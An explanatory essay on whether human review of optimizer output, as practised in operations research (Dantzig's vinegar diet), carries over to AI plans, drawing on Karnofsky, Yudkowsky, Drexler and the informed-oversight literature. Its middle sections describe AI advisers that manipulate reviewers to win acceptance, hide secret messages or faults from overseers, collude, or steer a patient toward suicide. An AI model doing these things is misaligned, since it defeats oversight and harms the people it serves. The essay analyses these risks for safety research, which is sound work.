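# Does human inspection of optimizer output carry over from operations research to AI?

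## How operations research checks a plan before using it

Operations research applies mathematical models to help organizations decide how to use limited people, machines, money and time. It began in Britain during the Second World War, when scientists studied how the Royal Air Force could run its radar defences more efficiently, and later spread to factories, refineries, airlines and banks. In a typical project, an analyst describes a decision in equations, a computer finds the best-scoring plan, and people examine that plan before anyone acts on it. Rajgopal, in *Principles and Applications of Operations Research*, a handbook chapter for industrial engineers, treats the method as an aid to judgment and leaves the final decision to a person "who has knowledge that cannot be exactly quantified".

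### Objectives, constraints and corners

An optimizer is a procedure that searches possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective. The objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, such as profit or cost. A constraint is a condition a plan must meet to be allowed.

Rajgopal's teaching example is a factory that makes gizmos, at a profit of $10 each, and widgets, at $9. Three resources limit production. If G is the number of gizmos and W the number of widgets, the problem is to maximize 10G + 9W while keeping

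- 0.7G + W at or below 630,
- G + ⅔W at or below 708,
- 0.1G + 0.25W at or below 135.

The best plan is 540 gizmos and 252 widgets, for a profit of $7,668. It uses up the first two resources. A manager who made as many gizmos as possible, because each earns more than a widget, would make 708 gizmos and no widgets, for a profit of $7,080.

This model is linear, so every extra gizmo adds the same profit and uses the same resources, however many gizmos the plan already contains. If swapping a few widgets for gizmos raises the score, swapping more raises it at the same rate until a constraint prevents further swaps. A linear model therefore has its best plan at a corner of the allowed region, where constraints meet, and that plan is moderate only if the constraints happen to meet somewhere moderate.

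Corners also leave most options at zero. In 1945 the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would meet nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. With nine requirements, there is always a cheapest diet that uses nine foods or fewer. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) reports that the actual answer uses five: wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans, at $39.69 a year. Stigler had no exact method but came within 24 cents of that cost. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes his warning that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone".

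Dominguez Velad's *Diet lecture*, a tutorial for the modelling language AMPL, finds the cheapest way to get a week's supply of four vitamins from eight kinds of precooked dinner. The answer is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, for $88.20. The arithmetic and data are correct, but the result is an absurd optimum, meaning a plan that is best by the model and plainly unacceptable to a person who understands the situation.

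A single wrong entry in the data can produce one too. Suppose a dieter wants to feel as full as possible on 1,500 kcal a day and has only bread and vinegar. (The numbers are invented.) Vinegar is nearly all water, so its true "fullness" is tiny, but somebody has recorded it as 1.0 per gram.

| Food | kcal per gram | Fullness per gram | Fullness per kcal | Grams in 1,500 kcal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
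| Bread | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 600 | 360 |
| Vinegar, true value | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 7,500 | 300 |
| Vinegar, as recorded | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5 | 7,500 | 7,500 |

Because calories are the only constraint, the optimal plan fills the entire calorie budget with the food that has the most fullness per kcal. With correct data, the plan is 600 grams of bread. With the misrecorded value, it is 7.5 kg of vinegar, which scores 7,500 but would actually provide 300 units of fullness, less than the bread. A much smaller error, such as recording 0.05 instead of 0.04, would also replace all of the bread with vinegar, because vinegar overtakes bread once its recorded value passes 0.048.

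With the entry corrected, the diet is again nothing but bread. If the dieter then limits bread to 200 grams for variety, the bread provides 500 kcal and the remaining 1,000 kcal come from 5 kg of vinegar, even though every number in the table is now correct.

### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, the American mathematician who in 1947 devised the simplex method for solving linear models, had the same experience with real food. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that he had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, in the early 1950s, and that his doctor had told him to lose weight. He decided to let a linear model choose his meals, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day, and had data on over 500 foods punched into cards for RAND's IBM 701 computer. To avoid hunger, he had the model maximize fullness, which he measured as the weight of a food minus the weight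 of the water in it. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought this was crazy, since analysts solve models for other people to follow, but Dantzig planned to eat the meals himself, and his wife Anne was to cook them.

George Dantzig's wife found the first menu from his diet program a bit weird but conceivable, until he read out the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. She laughed, and he went looking for a mistake. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water content, so the program counted all of its weight towards making him feel full. He decided that vinegar was not a food and took it out.

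The next day's menu looked plausible apart from 200 bouillon cubes. The number was obviously odd, but Dantzig learned what was wrong with it only by trying the cubes. At breakfast he dissolved four in a cup of hot water and had to spit out the brine. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements put no limit on salt. The doctor replied that they didn't need one, because most people have enough sense not to eat too much of it. The salt limit was a missing constraint, a condition people care about that nobody wrote into the model, so the optimizer was free to violate it. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes a day, which he says was the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

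The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would even make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered to buy finely milled bran and limit him to a couple of cupfuls. Dantzig put an upper bound on bran and ran the model again. The new menu was almost identical, but it replaced the bran with two pounds of blackstrap molasses, apparently because the two have similar nutritional contents. Nobody corrected the model this time. Anne had had enough, so she put him on her own diet, which used some good ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

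Each repair exposed the next fault because it ruled out only one solution, and the optimizer then found the next-best one, which violated some other unwritten condition. The repairs were also narrow. The limit on bouillon cubes ruled out only the cubes, whereas a limit on total salt would have ruled out every other salty food as well. The limit on bran failed in the same way because it did not cover a close substitute.

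Repairs can also add too many constraints. When Dominguez Velad adds a minimum and maximum for each dinner, a calorie range and a sodium limit to the macaroni problem, no plan satisfies all of them. Loosening the sodium limit gives a diet that is at least a starting point, at $118.06, about a third more than the macaroni plan.

Dantzig wrote this account some forty years later, as a funny story, and the vinegar figure is hard to take literally. Five hundred US gallons weigh about 1,900 kg. At a realistic 0.2 kcal per gram, that is some 380,000 kcal, so either his data listed vinegar with almost no calories or the number was exaggerated in retelling. The sequence of faults doesn't depend on that figure. The favourable conditions matter more: the menu was short, the errors were glaring, there was only one plan a day, and the two people reading it would have to cook and eat the food.

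In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that when an objective depends on only some of a problem's variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Salt was such a variable in Dantzig's model. It appeared in neither the objective nor the constraints, but bouillon contains salt and counted toward the objective, so the amount of salt rose with the amount of bouillon.

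The word "often" is needed in that sentence because an optimizer cannot improve the score by moving a variable that has no connection to it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, adds that the remark probably holds when maximizing drives the scored variables to values that would not occur naturally, but might not hold when they need only reach plausible ones.

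### The usual sequence

Analysts routinely do the kind of checking that the Dantzigs improvised at supper time. They formulate the problem, solve it, vary the inputs, show the result to people who know the work, run a pilot, and then implement the plan.

A missing constraint is easiest to catch during formulation. Rajgopal wants a team drawn from several departments, because people in one department often miss limits that are obvious in another, and he suggests starting with a long list of possible constraints and cutting it down. The solution to the model is then "only a proposal", according to the University of Texas's course notes on the process, and the decision maker may change it to allow for matters the model leaves out.

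Varying the inputs, or "what-if" analysis, shows how far the plan depends on numbers that may be wrong. Rajgopal asks whether the factory's plan would change if the estimated profit on widgets were 5% too high, and finds that it would not. The same 540 gizmos and 252 widgets remain the best plan for any widget profit between about $6.67 and $14.29. Below that range, the best plan includes no widgets. This test is useful, but a bad plan can pass it. In the bread and vinegar example, an analyst could halve or double vinegar's recorded fullness and the answer would still be 7.5 kg of vinegar, so the absurd plan would count as extremely robust.

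Face validity is whether a model's assumptions and results look right to people who know the real situation. *Validation*, an encyclopedia entry by Gass and Harris (2001), discusses it alongside predictive validity, which is how well the model predicts events that its builders did not use in making it. Testing predictive validity takes data and time, but someone with the right knowledge, as Anne Dantzig had, can check face validity in a few minutes.

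It matters who does the checking. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, writes about simulations, but optimizers have the same problem. The team that built a model often decides whether it is valid. Sargent prefers to have the users decide, or, for large models built by several teams, an independent third party. He also recommends testing a model under extreme and unlikely conditions to see whether its output stays plausible. An optimizer does a version of this without anyone planning it, because it goes to the extremes of what its constraints allow, where a model is most likely to be wrong.

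A pilot run is a trial of the plan on a small scale, or beside the old method, before full use. Rajgopal's steps do not name pilot runs, but companies have relied on them, as the delivery firm UPS did with its routing software. Dantzig did a pilot run of sorts when he put four bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water and learned from one mouthful what was wrong with the bouillon.

Sargent expects this sequence to repeat, with several versions of a model before a valid one and fresh checks after every change. He notes that each further gain in confidence costs more than the last. Checking is still needed after implementation. The University of Texas notes that organizations turn solutions into procedures and repeat them almost automatically, and that some of these procedures outlive the problem they were meant to solve. People in operations research have therefore often reviewed a procedure carefully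 and then let it run without reading every plan it produced.

### What might be different with AI

This checking depends on Rajgopal's claim, made in passing, that if the model leaves out an important constraint, the solution will be "clearly recognized as being infeasible", and the analyst can go back and fix the model. The claim is true for vinegar and bouillon, but Rajgopal doesn't say how often it is true. Conversable Economist, retelling Dantzig's story with AI in mind, cautions that results can also be deeply flawed in ways that are not obvious.

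Operations research is most comparable to AI when the optimizer is a bounded AI service, meaning an AI system built for one task, with limits on its scope, time, resources and effects. Such services are the basic components in researcher Eric Drexler's account of how people might use advanced AI while keeping control of it. Even with a bounded service, three changes could stop the check from working.

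Dantzig traced the vinegar to a single wrong entry because every number in his model's table stood for something, such as the water in a food. People cannot read an opaque model, such as a large neural network, and follow how it gets from input to output. A reviewer of such a model's plan, who can accept, change or reject it, might still see that the vinegar is absurd, but would have no entry to look up and correct.

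A system that writes programs or strategies also searches a much larger space, and it can build plans from pieces that nobody listed. Operations research had already moved to large problems, but people defined all the variables in advance. Stigler's problem had 77 foods, and by the 1990s, Rajgopal reports, Delta Air Lines was assigning aircraft to flights with a model of about 60,000 variables and 40,000 constraints. When there are more ways to score well, there may also be more bad plans that score well and look fine.

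The last is faster use. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators needed a total of about 120 working days to solve Stigler's problem. An IBM 701 took 12 minutes in 1953, and an ordinary PC took less than a second by 2000, according to *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), a press release from INFORMS, the operations research society. Faster solving didn't weaken the check as long as people still waited before acting. Dantzig got one menu a day and always had until supper to check it. Software that acts on its own output within seconds leaves no time for a check unless someone builds in a delay.

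## Arguments for and against relying on human review of AI plans

Dantzig's diet program produced a menu but could not order the food. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that people build even superhuman AI to work this way, and researchers still disagree about how much safety that would provide.

### Reading a plan like a map route

Karnofsky (2012) made the suggestion while explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute wanted to find out how to give a superhuman AI goals that match what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on such a system, even after 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback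 loops, and that nobody could experiment first in this case.

Karnofsky preferred what he called "tool AI", such as Google Maps. It scores several possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings and look at another. In Karnofsky's terms, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely results and other high-scoring actions.

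Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick people. It might misunderstand the question and rank a bad option first, but it would not be instructed to bring about the action it ranked highest. He also thought tools would be easy to build, because nearly all the software he knew of could calculate without acting on the results. If a tool needed more data, it could propose a way to collect them, and people could drop particular review steps once experience showed that this was safe. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

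Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that Karnofsky had passed too quickly over the step in which the tool explains its plan. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, reports that you must move a pawn or lose the game, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Similarly, if an AI offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't even verify for themselves that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

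Telling the system to make its plans understandable creates other problems. Yudkowsky adapts an example from a forum commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system predicts that the patient will kill himself if told he will soon die, so it tells him he will soon die. The statement is accurate, and his death eliminates the disease at no cost. Scoring the system on the accuracy of its explanations would therefore not rule out this answer. If the system were instead scored on how good the outcome is, a false explanation might score best if it led the patient to do what the system rates as good.

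Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without asking anyone, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the small part of software that does request their input. For the rest, he argued, getting human advice usually takes too much time or effort, or the advice adds too little. He left open whether a planning system of Karnofsky's kind might still be the best choice. He had thought a good deal about what people gain by having a person approve an AI's suggestion, but admitted that he hadn't got far in stating it precisely.

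Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reports a related worry from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom warned that some "oracles", AI systems that answer questions, might be able to recruit people as unwitting tools if they were very good at modelling the world, making plans and communicating. Drexler expects great demand for systems with all three abilities, since a useful design service needs them.

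Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which he thought the institute imagined as agents locked in a box. But a tool's answers also affect the world through the people who read them. Bostrom's warning applies to a tool if it selects its answers for their effect on the reader.

### Advice optimized for its result, given acceptance

Eric Drexler, who wrote his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that developers can avoid this by choosing the right objective for the adviser. He makes the argument in words, but symbols make it easier to follow. Let x be a plan and m the way the system presents it. Let p(x, m) be the probability that the reviewer accepts the plan, V(x) the expected value if people carry it out, and V₀ the expected value if they reject it.

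An adviser optimized for results maximizes

R(x, m) = p(x, m) · V(x) + (1 − p(x, m)) · V₀ = V₀ + p(x, m) · (V(x) − V₀).

An adviser optimized for results given acceptance maximizes

C(x) = V(x).

When V(x) is greater than V₀, R rises with the chance of acceptance, so the adviser gains from any presentation that makes acceptance more likely, including one that exaggerates benefits and plays down risks. C contains neither p nor m, so under C the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the reviewer. Drexler does not claim that the argument or its conclusion is new.

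The values in both formulas come from the adviser's model, which may be wrong. In this example, with invented numbers and V₀ set to zero, the model overrates two plans because it lacks a constraint.

| Proposal | Chance of acceptance | Value according to the model | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, described accurately | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Sound plan, risks played down | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
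| Plan with a glaring fault | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Plan with a fault that is hard to see | 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 300 |

An adviser that maximizes R proposes the plan whose fault is hard to see, and avoids the one with the glaring fault only because the reviewer would catch it. If the adviser maximizes C instead, it proposes the plan with the glaring fault. The reviewer rejects that plan and somebody can add the missing constraint, much as Dantzig did with bouillon. His vinegar menu was also harmless because his program did not select menus for how likely Anne was to accept them.

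C gives much less protection against the hidden fault, because it neither favours nor avoids faults that reviewers miss. If the correction rules out only the glaring version, the adviser's next proposal is the hidden one, with a score of 300. Drexler accepts this limit. He notes that removing the incentive to manipulate does not rule out options that satisfy the objective perversely, and that avoiding them depends on the quality of the options and their assessments. C also gives the sound plan 100 whether the description is accurate or misleading, so developers would have to reward accuracy separately.

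Developers also have to estimate V(x), and they can easily get it wrong. Suppose they average the results of clients who accepted the advice, and struggling firms fare badly whatever they do. Wording that puts struggling firms off will then raise the average without changing the plan. To avoid this, developers need to know what the plan would do for the same clients, which takes a controlled trial or a model they have good reason to trust. If they use reviewers' ratings in place of V(x), the adviser again earns its score by making a good impression. Researchers have since run experiments on how far this misleads human judges.

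Market pressure may have the same effect. Drexler warns that if developers compete and measure success by demand for their systems' output, the most popular advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that get the most attention are often false.

Drexler would have advisers offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and judge these by Pareto criteria, leaving out any option that another one matches on every count and beats on at least one. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) uses a military example. A commander states how much harm to civilians and damage to international opinion he would accept for a given effect on the enemy, and the system returns several good plans with different trade-offs. The system then doesn't have to infer what the commander wants, but the commander still depends on its estimate of how many civilians each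 plan would kill.

### What limits on a service can do

Drexler assumes that the inner workings of deep learning systems are opaque and may remain so, but argues that people can still know a good deal about what such a system can do. Information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs unless the system can infer it, and nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics alone. Developers can also keep a system from carrying memories from one task to the next, and they can monitor which other services it calls on. A system that organizes food production would have ordinary reasons to consult a service for food delivery, but consulting one for making neurotoxins should set off a warning, even if nobody could read the system's internal calculations.

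Some of these limits are hard to judge. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, an earlier version of the argument, concedes that it may be "extraordinarily hard" to say how much a system could infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world. The problem is worse for large language models, because their training text covers nearly every subject. For these systems, limits on memory, tools, computing time and access to current data are more useful than limits on general knowledge.

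Drexler also argues that strong optimization can limit what a system can do. A race car built for speed, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, if developers penalize a translation system for using computing power, optimization will remove any ability to plan routes. He expects risks to fall when objectives are limited in space, time and scope, and when they penalize resource use and side effects that matter to people.

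This is a reasonable argument against a translation system taking up route planning, but it does much less to address bad plans within the assigned task. Dantzig's program had one task, a fixed list of foods and no way to act on its answer, yet its diet still included the vinegar. Penalizing side effects would help, but only with those that somebody had thought of.

Drexler proposes to fill that gap with models that predict human approval, which could learn from news, history, fiction, law and philosophy. Such a model might well have predicted that people would reject a diet with 200 bouillon cubes a day. But he points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. If the planner does not predict a side effect, the approval model cannot flag it.

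Drexler uses engineering design as an example of how the parts work together. The system discusses the request with its users, turns it into a technical specification, then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores designs. Those that pass are screened and compared with competing designs, and monitoring continues after people start using them. This is close to the usual sequence in operations research. Drexler regards human oversight as part of the work, since the purpose of a design is to give people what they want.

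He adds that oversight is not enough to avoid "enormous problems", because systems can give people what they think they want and still do harm. He compares this to foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health. Human review won't stop a harmful plan if the reviewer also wants what it offers.

Human review also depends on people having enough time. Drexler expects machines to take over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. He argues that strategy is different because it unfolds slowly, and an AI that could make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. A slow strategy can still include fast responses. For example, the United States spent decades planning and revising its nuclear strategy, which includes swift counterstrikes.

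Under time pressure, he writes, a leader could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and make a "quick, gut choice". The leader would still make the choice, but without checking the options, relying instead on whoever had made sure they were excellent.

Drexler also argues that oversight need not slow AI research. People can set its goals, assess the results and watch for danger from outside the research process, and they cause delay only when they have to carry out steps within it. But this applies only to basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, whose products need not affect the world directly. Drexler sets world-facing applications aside and says many of them will need extensive human involvement. Diets, delivery routes and factory schedules are world-facing, so it doesn't follow that people could review them without delay.

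### Informed oversight

Human review is of little use if the reviewer can't tell a good option from a bad one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how this can happen even when the reviewer is more capable than the system under review, and called it the informed oversight problem. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) formalizes the problem. Agent A produces an output y, and a smarter overseer B rewards A with B(y). B wants A to maximize U(y), the output's true worth. This works if B(y) estimates U(y) so well that A can't predict its errors. But while producing y, A may think of things that B does not.

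In one example, A solves a sudoku puzzle and shows B only some of the numbers. Even if B is better at sudoku, B may be unable to tell whether those numbers belong to any complete solution, because most of the solutions B finds don't match them.

In another example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages, but can't distinguish them from pictures that do. B has to give both kinds the same score, so A has no reason to leave the messages out.

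A third example uses a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to run forwards and practically impossible to reverse. B wants outputs that came from inputs beginning with 111. A can easily start from such an input, but B sees only the output and can't work back to the input to check it.

A comment on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* points out an important difference between these cases. In the sudoku example, A can justify its answer by showing the complete grid, and in the one-way function example, it can reveal the input. In the cat picture example, A can't justify a clean picture this way, because there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. Finding a hidden message, however, does prove that a picture isn't clean.

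B could try to follow A's reasoning as well as its output, but jessicat notes that this requires B to understand something about how A works. B lacks that understanding if A is an opaque model. Christiano suggested adding a reward for informative explanations to the overseer's rating of the action. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, sees a problem when a good explanation lowers that rating. For example, if an honest explanation earned 2 points for being informative but exposed a fault that lowered the rating by 5, A would score higher by leaving the fault out.

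Saunders offers another solution in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, which assumes that people can describe a set of hints that always contains at least one that would help the overseer detect the concealment. That assumption seems hard to meet when nobody has thought of the fault.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

A common argument for human review is that checking a plan is easier than finding one. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as solving a Rubik's Cube, which Yudkowsky mentions. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20. You can check one of the program's solutions by making the moves, but proving that no shorter solution exists can be far harder.

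Linear models make it unusually easy to check even that a plan is the best possible. For the factory that makes gizmos and widgets, multiplying the first constraint by 4.375 and the second by 6.9375, then adding them, gives 10G + 9W, the profit, on the left-hand side and 7,668 on the right. No plan that meets both constraints can therefore earn more than $7,668, and 540 gizmos and 252 widgets earn exactly that. The optimizer can supply the two multipliers, and anyone with a calculator can check the arithmetic.

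A reviewer who gets no help can check the partial sudoku only by finishing it. The DNA sequence is even harder to check, because reading it doesn't help at all. Software such as DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of many proteins, but a reviewer who relies on it is trusting a second opaque model. Even the right shape wouldn't prove that the protein cures anything, so somebody has to make the protein and test it.

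| Claim | How to check it | Is checking easier than finding? |
|---|---|---|
| These moves solve the cube | Make the moves | Yes, much easier |
| This production plan earns the most the constraints allow | Use the multipliers | Yes |
| These numbers belong to a sudoku solution | Ask for the complete grid | Yes, but only with the grid |
| This DNA sequence gives a protein that cures a cancer | Make the protein and run trials | Not by reading it, and trials are slow |
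| This picture contains no secret message | Look for one | No, since finding nothing proves little |
| This plan violates no unwritten condition | Look for a violation, or run a pilot | Often not, for the same reason |

The last row matters most for operations research. The multipliers prove that the factory's plan is best according to the model, but they can't show that the model contains everything people care about. As with a secret message, a reviewer can prove that a constraint is missing by finding one example, but can't prove that none is missing, however much they read. Anne Dantzig could reject a menu after reading one line, but a menu that looked fine to her showed only that she had found nothing wrong.

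Yudkowsky and jessicat therefore have good grounds for disputing the general claim. Karnofsky's proposal works best when the user already knows what would make a plan bad and can see it in the display, as with a map route. Drexler's proposal relies on good assessments of the options, so the difficulty shifts to whoever makes or checks those assessments. How often reviewers miss a fault matters as much as how hard the plan was to find.

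### Competing planners and critics

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* has AI do more of the checking. Several models propose plans and criticize each other's, and people choose among the plans with advice from AI systems that point out problems. Specialized systems then carry out limited tasks with set budgets, other systems monitor the results, and people revise the plans. Drexler compares this to the way institutions build spacecraft, where no one person understands everything.

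Critics of this kind can help with the imbalance in the cat example. A fault may be hard to find but easy to recognize once someone points it out, so a machine can search for faults and a person can check what it finds. The person still has to separate real faults from false alarms, and critics trained on data similar to the planner's may share its blind spots.

Drexler calls for diverse models in opposing roles, partly to prevent them from colluding, but Yudkowsky denies that collusion is easy to prevent. Others doubt that a supervising model trained on small, safe plans could judge large, dangerous ones. Christiano has asked in response why the planner would generalize to such plans if the supervisor can't. One possible answer, drawn from informed oversight, is that the planner may know things about its own plan that the supervisor does not.

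For software, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a stronger kind of check. AI systems would write code together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and "the proof checks or it doesn't". Nobody would need to understand how the model came up with the code. People would still need to review the specification, though, because a program can meet it fully and still violate a condition that nobody included.

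Other critics think human review won't survive competition. In a conflict, they argue, a side that waits for people to choose among plans will lose ground to a side whose AI observes, decides and acts by itself. In business, someone who just wants more money may likewise prefer an agent that earns it unsupervised to a service that presents options. Drexler's supporters reply that armies and engineering firms insist on acceptance tests, and that a system that keeps modifying itself can't meaningfully pass one, because the version in use is no longer the one people tested. This reply answers the case for self-modifying agents better than the case for fast ones, since a fixed system can pass its tests and then act without waiting for human review.

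## What determines whether a reviewer catches a bad plan

A bad plan can get past human review because the reviewer misses its fault or because nobody reads it. A small model shows how these two failures combine and what happens when an optimizer picks the best of many plans. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured, so the results matter only for how they change with the inputs.

### How many defects get through

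Suppose a system produces N outputs, of which a share p are defective. People review a share r of the outputs, picked at random. The detection rate s is the share of defective outputs that a reviewer flags among those examined. There are N·p defects in total, and reviewers flag r·s of them. If somebody stops every flagged output, the expected number of defects released is

N·p·(1 − r·s).

| Case | N | p | r | s | Defects released |
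|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan, carefully reviewed | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 outputs a day | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 94 a day |
| Same, with better reviewers | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 90.5 a day |
| Same, with everything reviewed | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.6 | 40 a day |
| Same, with both improvements | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 a day |

Review removes 95% of the risk from the single plan but only 6% of the defects from the daily stream. Each output in the stream is still slightly less likely to be defective after review than the plan is (0.94% against 1.5%), but with 10,000 outputs a day, 94 defects get through. Whether 94 small defects a day are worse than a 1.5% chance of one bad factory plan depends on how much harm each does.

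Better reviewers hardly help while they read only a tenth of the outputs. If a fraction p of the N daily outputs is defective, and reviewers read K outputs and catch a fraction s of the defects in them, then p·(N − K·s) defects are released. Once reviewers are at capacity, each extra output adds p defects on average. For example, if 1% of outputs are defective and reviewers read 1,000 a day and catch 60% of the defects in them, doubling the daily outputs from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the number of released defects from 94 to 194.

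Choosing what people review helps them catch more defects. If a screening program put half of each day's 100 defects into the tenth of the output that people review, they would catch 30 instead of 6, and 70 would get through.

The model leaves out false alarms, which are a bigger problem when defects are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs. For the carefully reviewed plan, a flag would be right about 89% of the time. In the stream, reviewers would flag 6 defective outputs and about 50 sound ones each day, so a flag would be right about 11% of the time.

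### What review leaves behind

A single detection rate also doesn't distinguish visible defects, which a reviewer would usually notice, from hidden defects, which look acceptable on inspection. For example, reviewers who inspect every plan in a set of 1,000 might catch 95% of the visible defects but 5% of the hidden ones.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 880 | 880 |
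| Plans with visible defects | 100 | 5 |
| Plans with hidden defects | 20 | 19 |
| Share defective | 12% | 2.7% |
| Hidden share of the defects | 17% | 79% |

The reviewers caught 96 of the 120 defective plans, or 80%. Most of the defects they missed are hidden ones, which they rarely catch. A second review by equally skilled people would catch nearly all the remaining visible defects and about one hidden one, lowering the defective share only from 2.7% to 2.0%.

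The detection rate can also fall without any change in the reviewers. If developers fixed every visible fault before review, the reviewers would catch only one of the 20 remaining defective plans, and their detection rate would drop from 80% to 5%. But 19 bad plans would get through instead of 24, so a lower detection rate doesn't by itself mean that a system has become more dangerous.

### Choosing the best of many approved plans

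So far, every approved plan has had the same chance of being used. An optimizer, however, proposes the one with the highest score. Suppose that a defective plan always outscores a sound one. The best of n approvable plans is then sound only if all n are sound, so if q is the defective share after review, the chance that the best one is defective is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 2.7%, this gives:

| Approvable plans, n | Chance that the best one is defective |
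|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 26 | 50% |
| 100 | 93% |

The reviewer doesn't need to read all of these plans. She will end up with the same plan if she starts with the highest-scoring one and goes down the list until she accepts one. The Dantzigs worked this way, rejecting the vinegar and then the bouillon. In the model, she would typically reject a few glaring failures and then approve a plan whose fault she can't see. The rejections might make her more confident, since the check seems to be working.

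### When a defect raises the score

The assumption that the optimizer will pick a defective plan is most reasonable when the defect is a missing constraint. Suppose the analyst at the gizmo and widget factory forgets the second resource limit. The model's best plan is now 900 gizmos and no widgets, for a profit of $9,000 instead of $7,668, but the factory can't carry it out. Any plan that meets the remaining limits and earns more than $7,668 must violate the forgotten one, so a thorough search is certain to pick such a plan.

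Even in this example, an optimizer won't always exploit a forgotten constraint. A plan for 750 gizmos and no widgets also breaks the forgotten limit but earns only $7,500, so a short search might miss the plans that earn more by breaking it. Forgetting a constraint may also be harmless. The best plan uses only 117 of the 135 units of the third resource, so the analyst could leave out that limit and get the same answer.

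Some defects don't affect the score, so the top-scoring plan is defective 2.7% of the time no matter how many plans the optimizer compares. If a defect lowers the score, as when a program crashes during its tests, more search makes the optimizer less likely to choose a plan with that defect.

Researchers can use language models to study the cases in between. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a question, and a scoring program rates them and selects the highest-rated one. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat this as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. The result depends mostly on the two groups' average scores when n is small, but when n is large it depends on their upper tails, meaning how often each group produces extremely high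 scores.

If both groups' scores follow bell curves, and incorrect answers have a lower average but a wider spread, more sampling helps at first and then hurts. With μ for the averages, σ for the standard deviations, and c and w for correct and wrong answers, the top wrong answer catches up at roughly

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)].

Suppose the averages differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If theirs is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Because n* is so sensitive to spread, someone who knows only the average quality of the scores can't tell which case applies. The formula is a first approximation. It ignores how common wrong answers are, so rare ones would take longer to win than it predicts.

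Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Whether or Where?* by looking at scoring errors. If errors follow a bell curve and are unrelated to an answer's quality, more search keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme score is better evidence of an error than of a good answer, and the benefit of search eventually disappears. If bad answers also have the largest errors, selection can do worse than picking at random. A missing constraint resembles this last case because it inflates the scores of exactly the plans that violate it.

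When Gui and colleagues tested real sets of answers with several scoring models, more search rarely did harm, and all the failures were in code generation. The 93% in the table is therefore a worst case, not a forecast for AI systems in general. But many of these sets had only 32 answers per question, too few to rule out trouble in a larger search. If a scoring fault affects only the top 0.1% of answers by score, the highest-scoring of 10 answers comes from that group about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63% of the time. A pilot run with a small search could therefore miss the fault.

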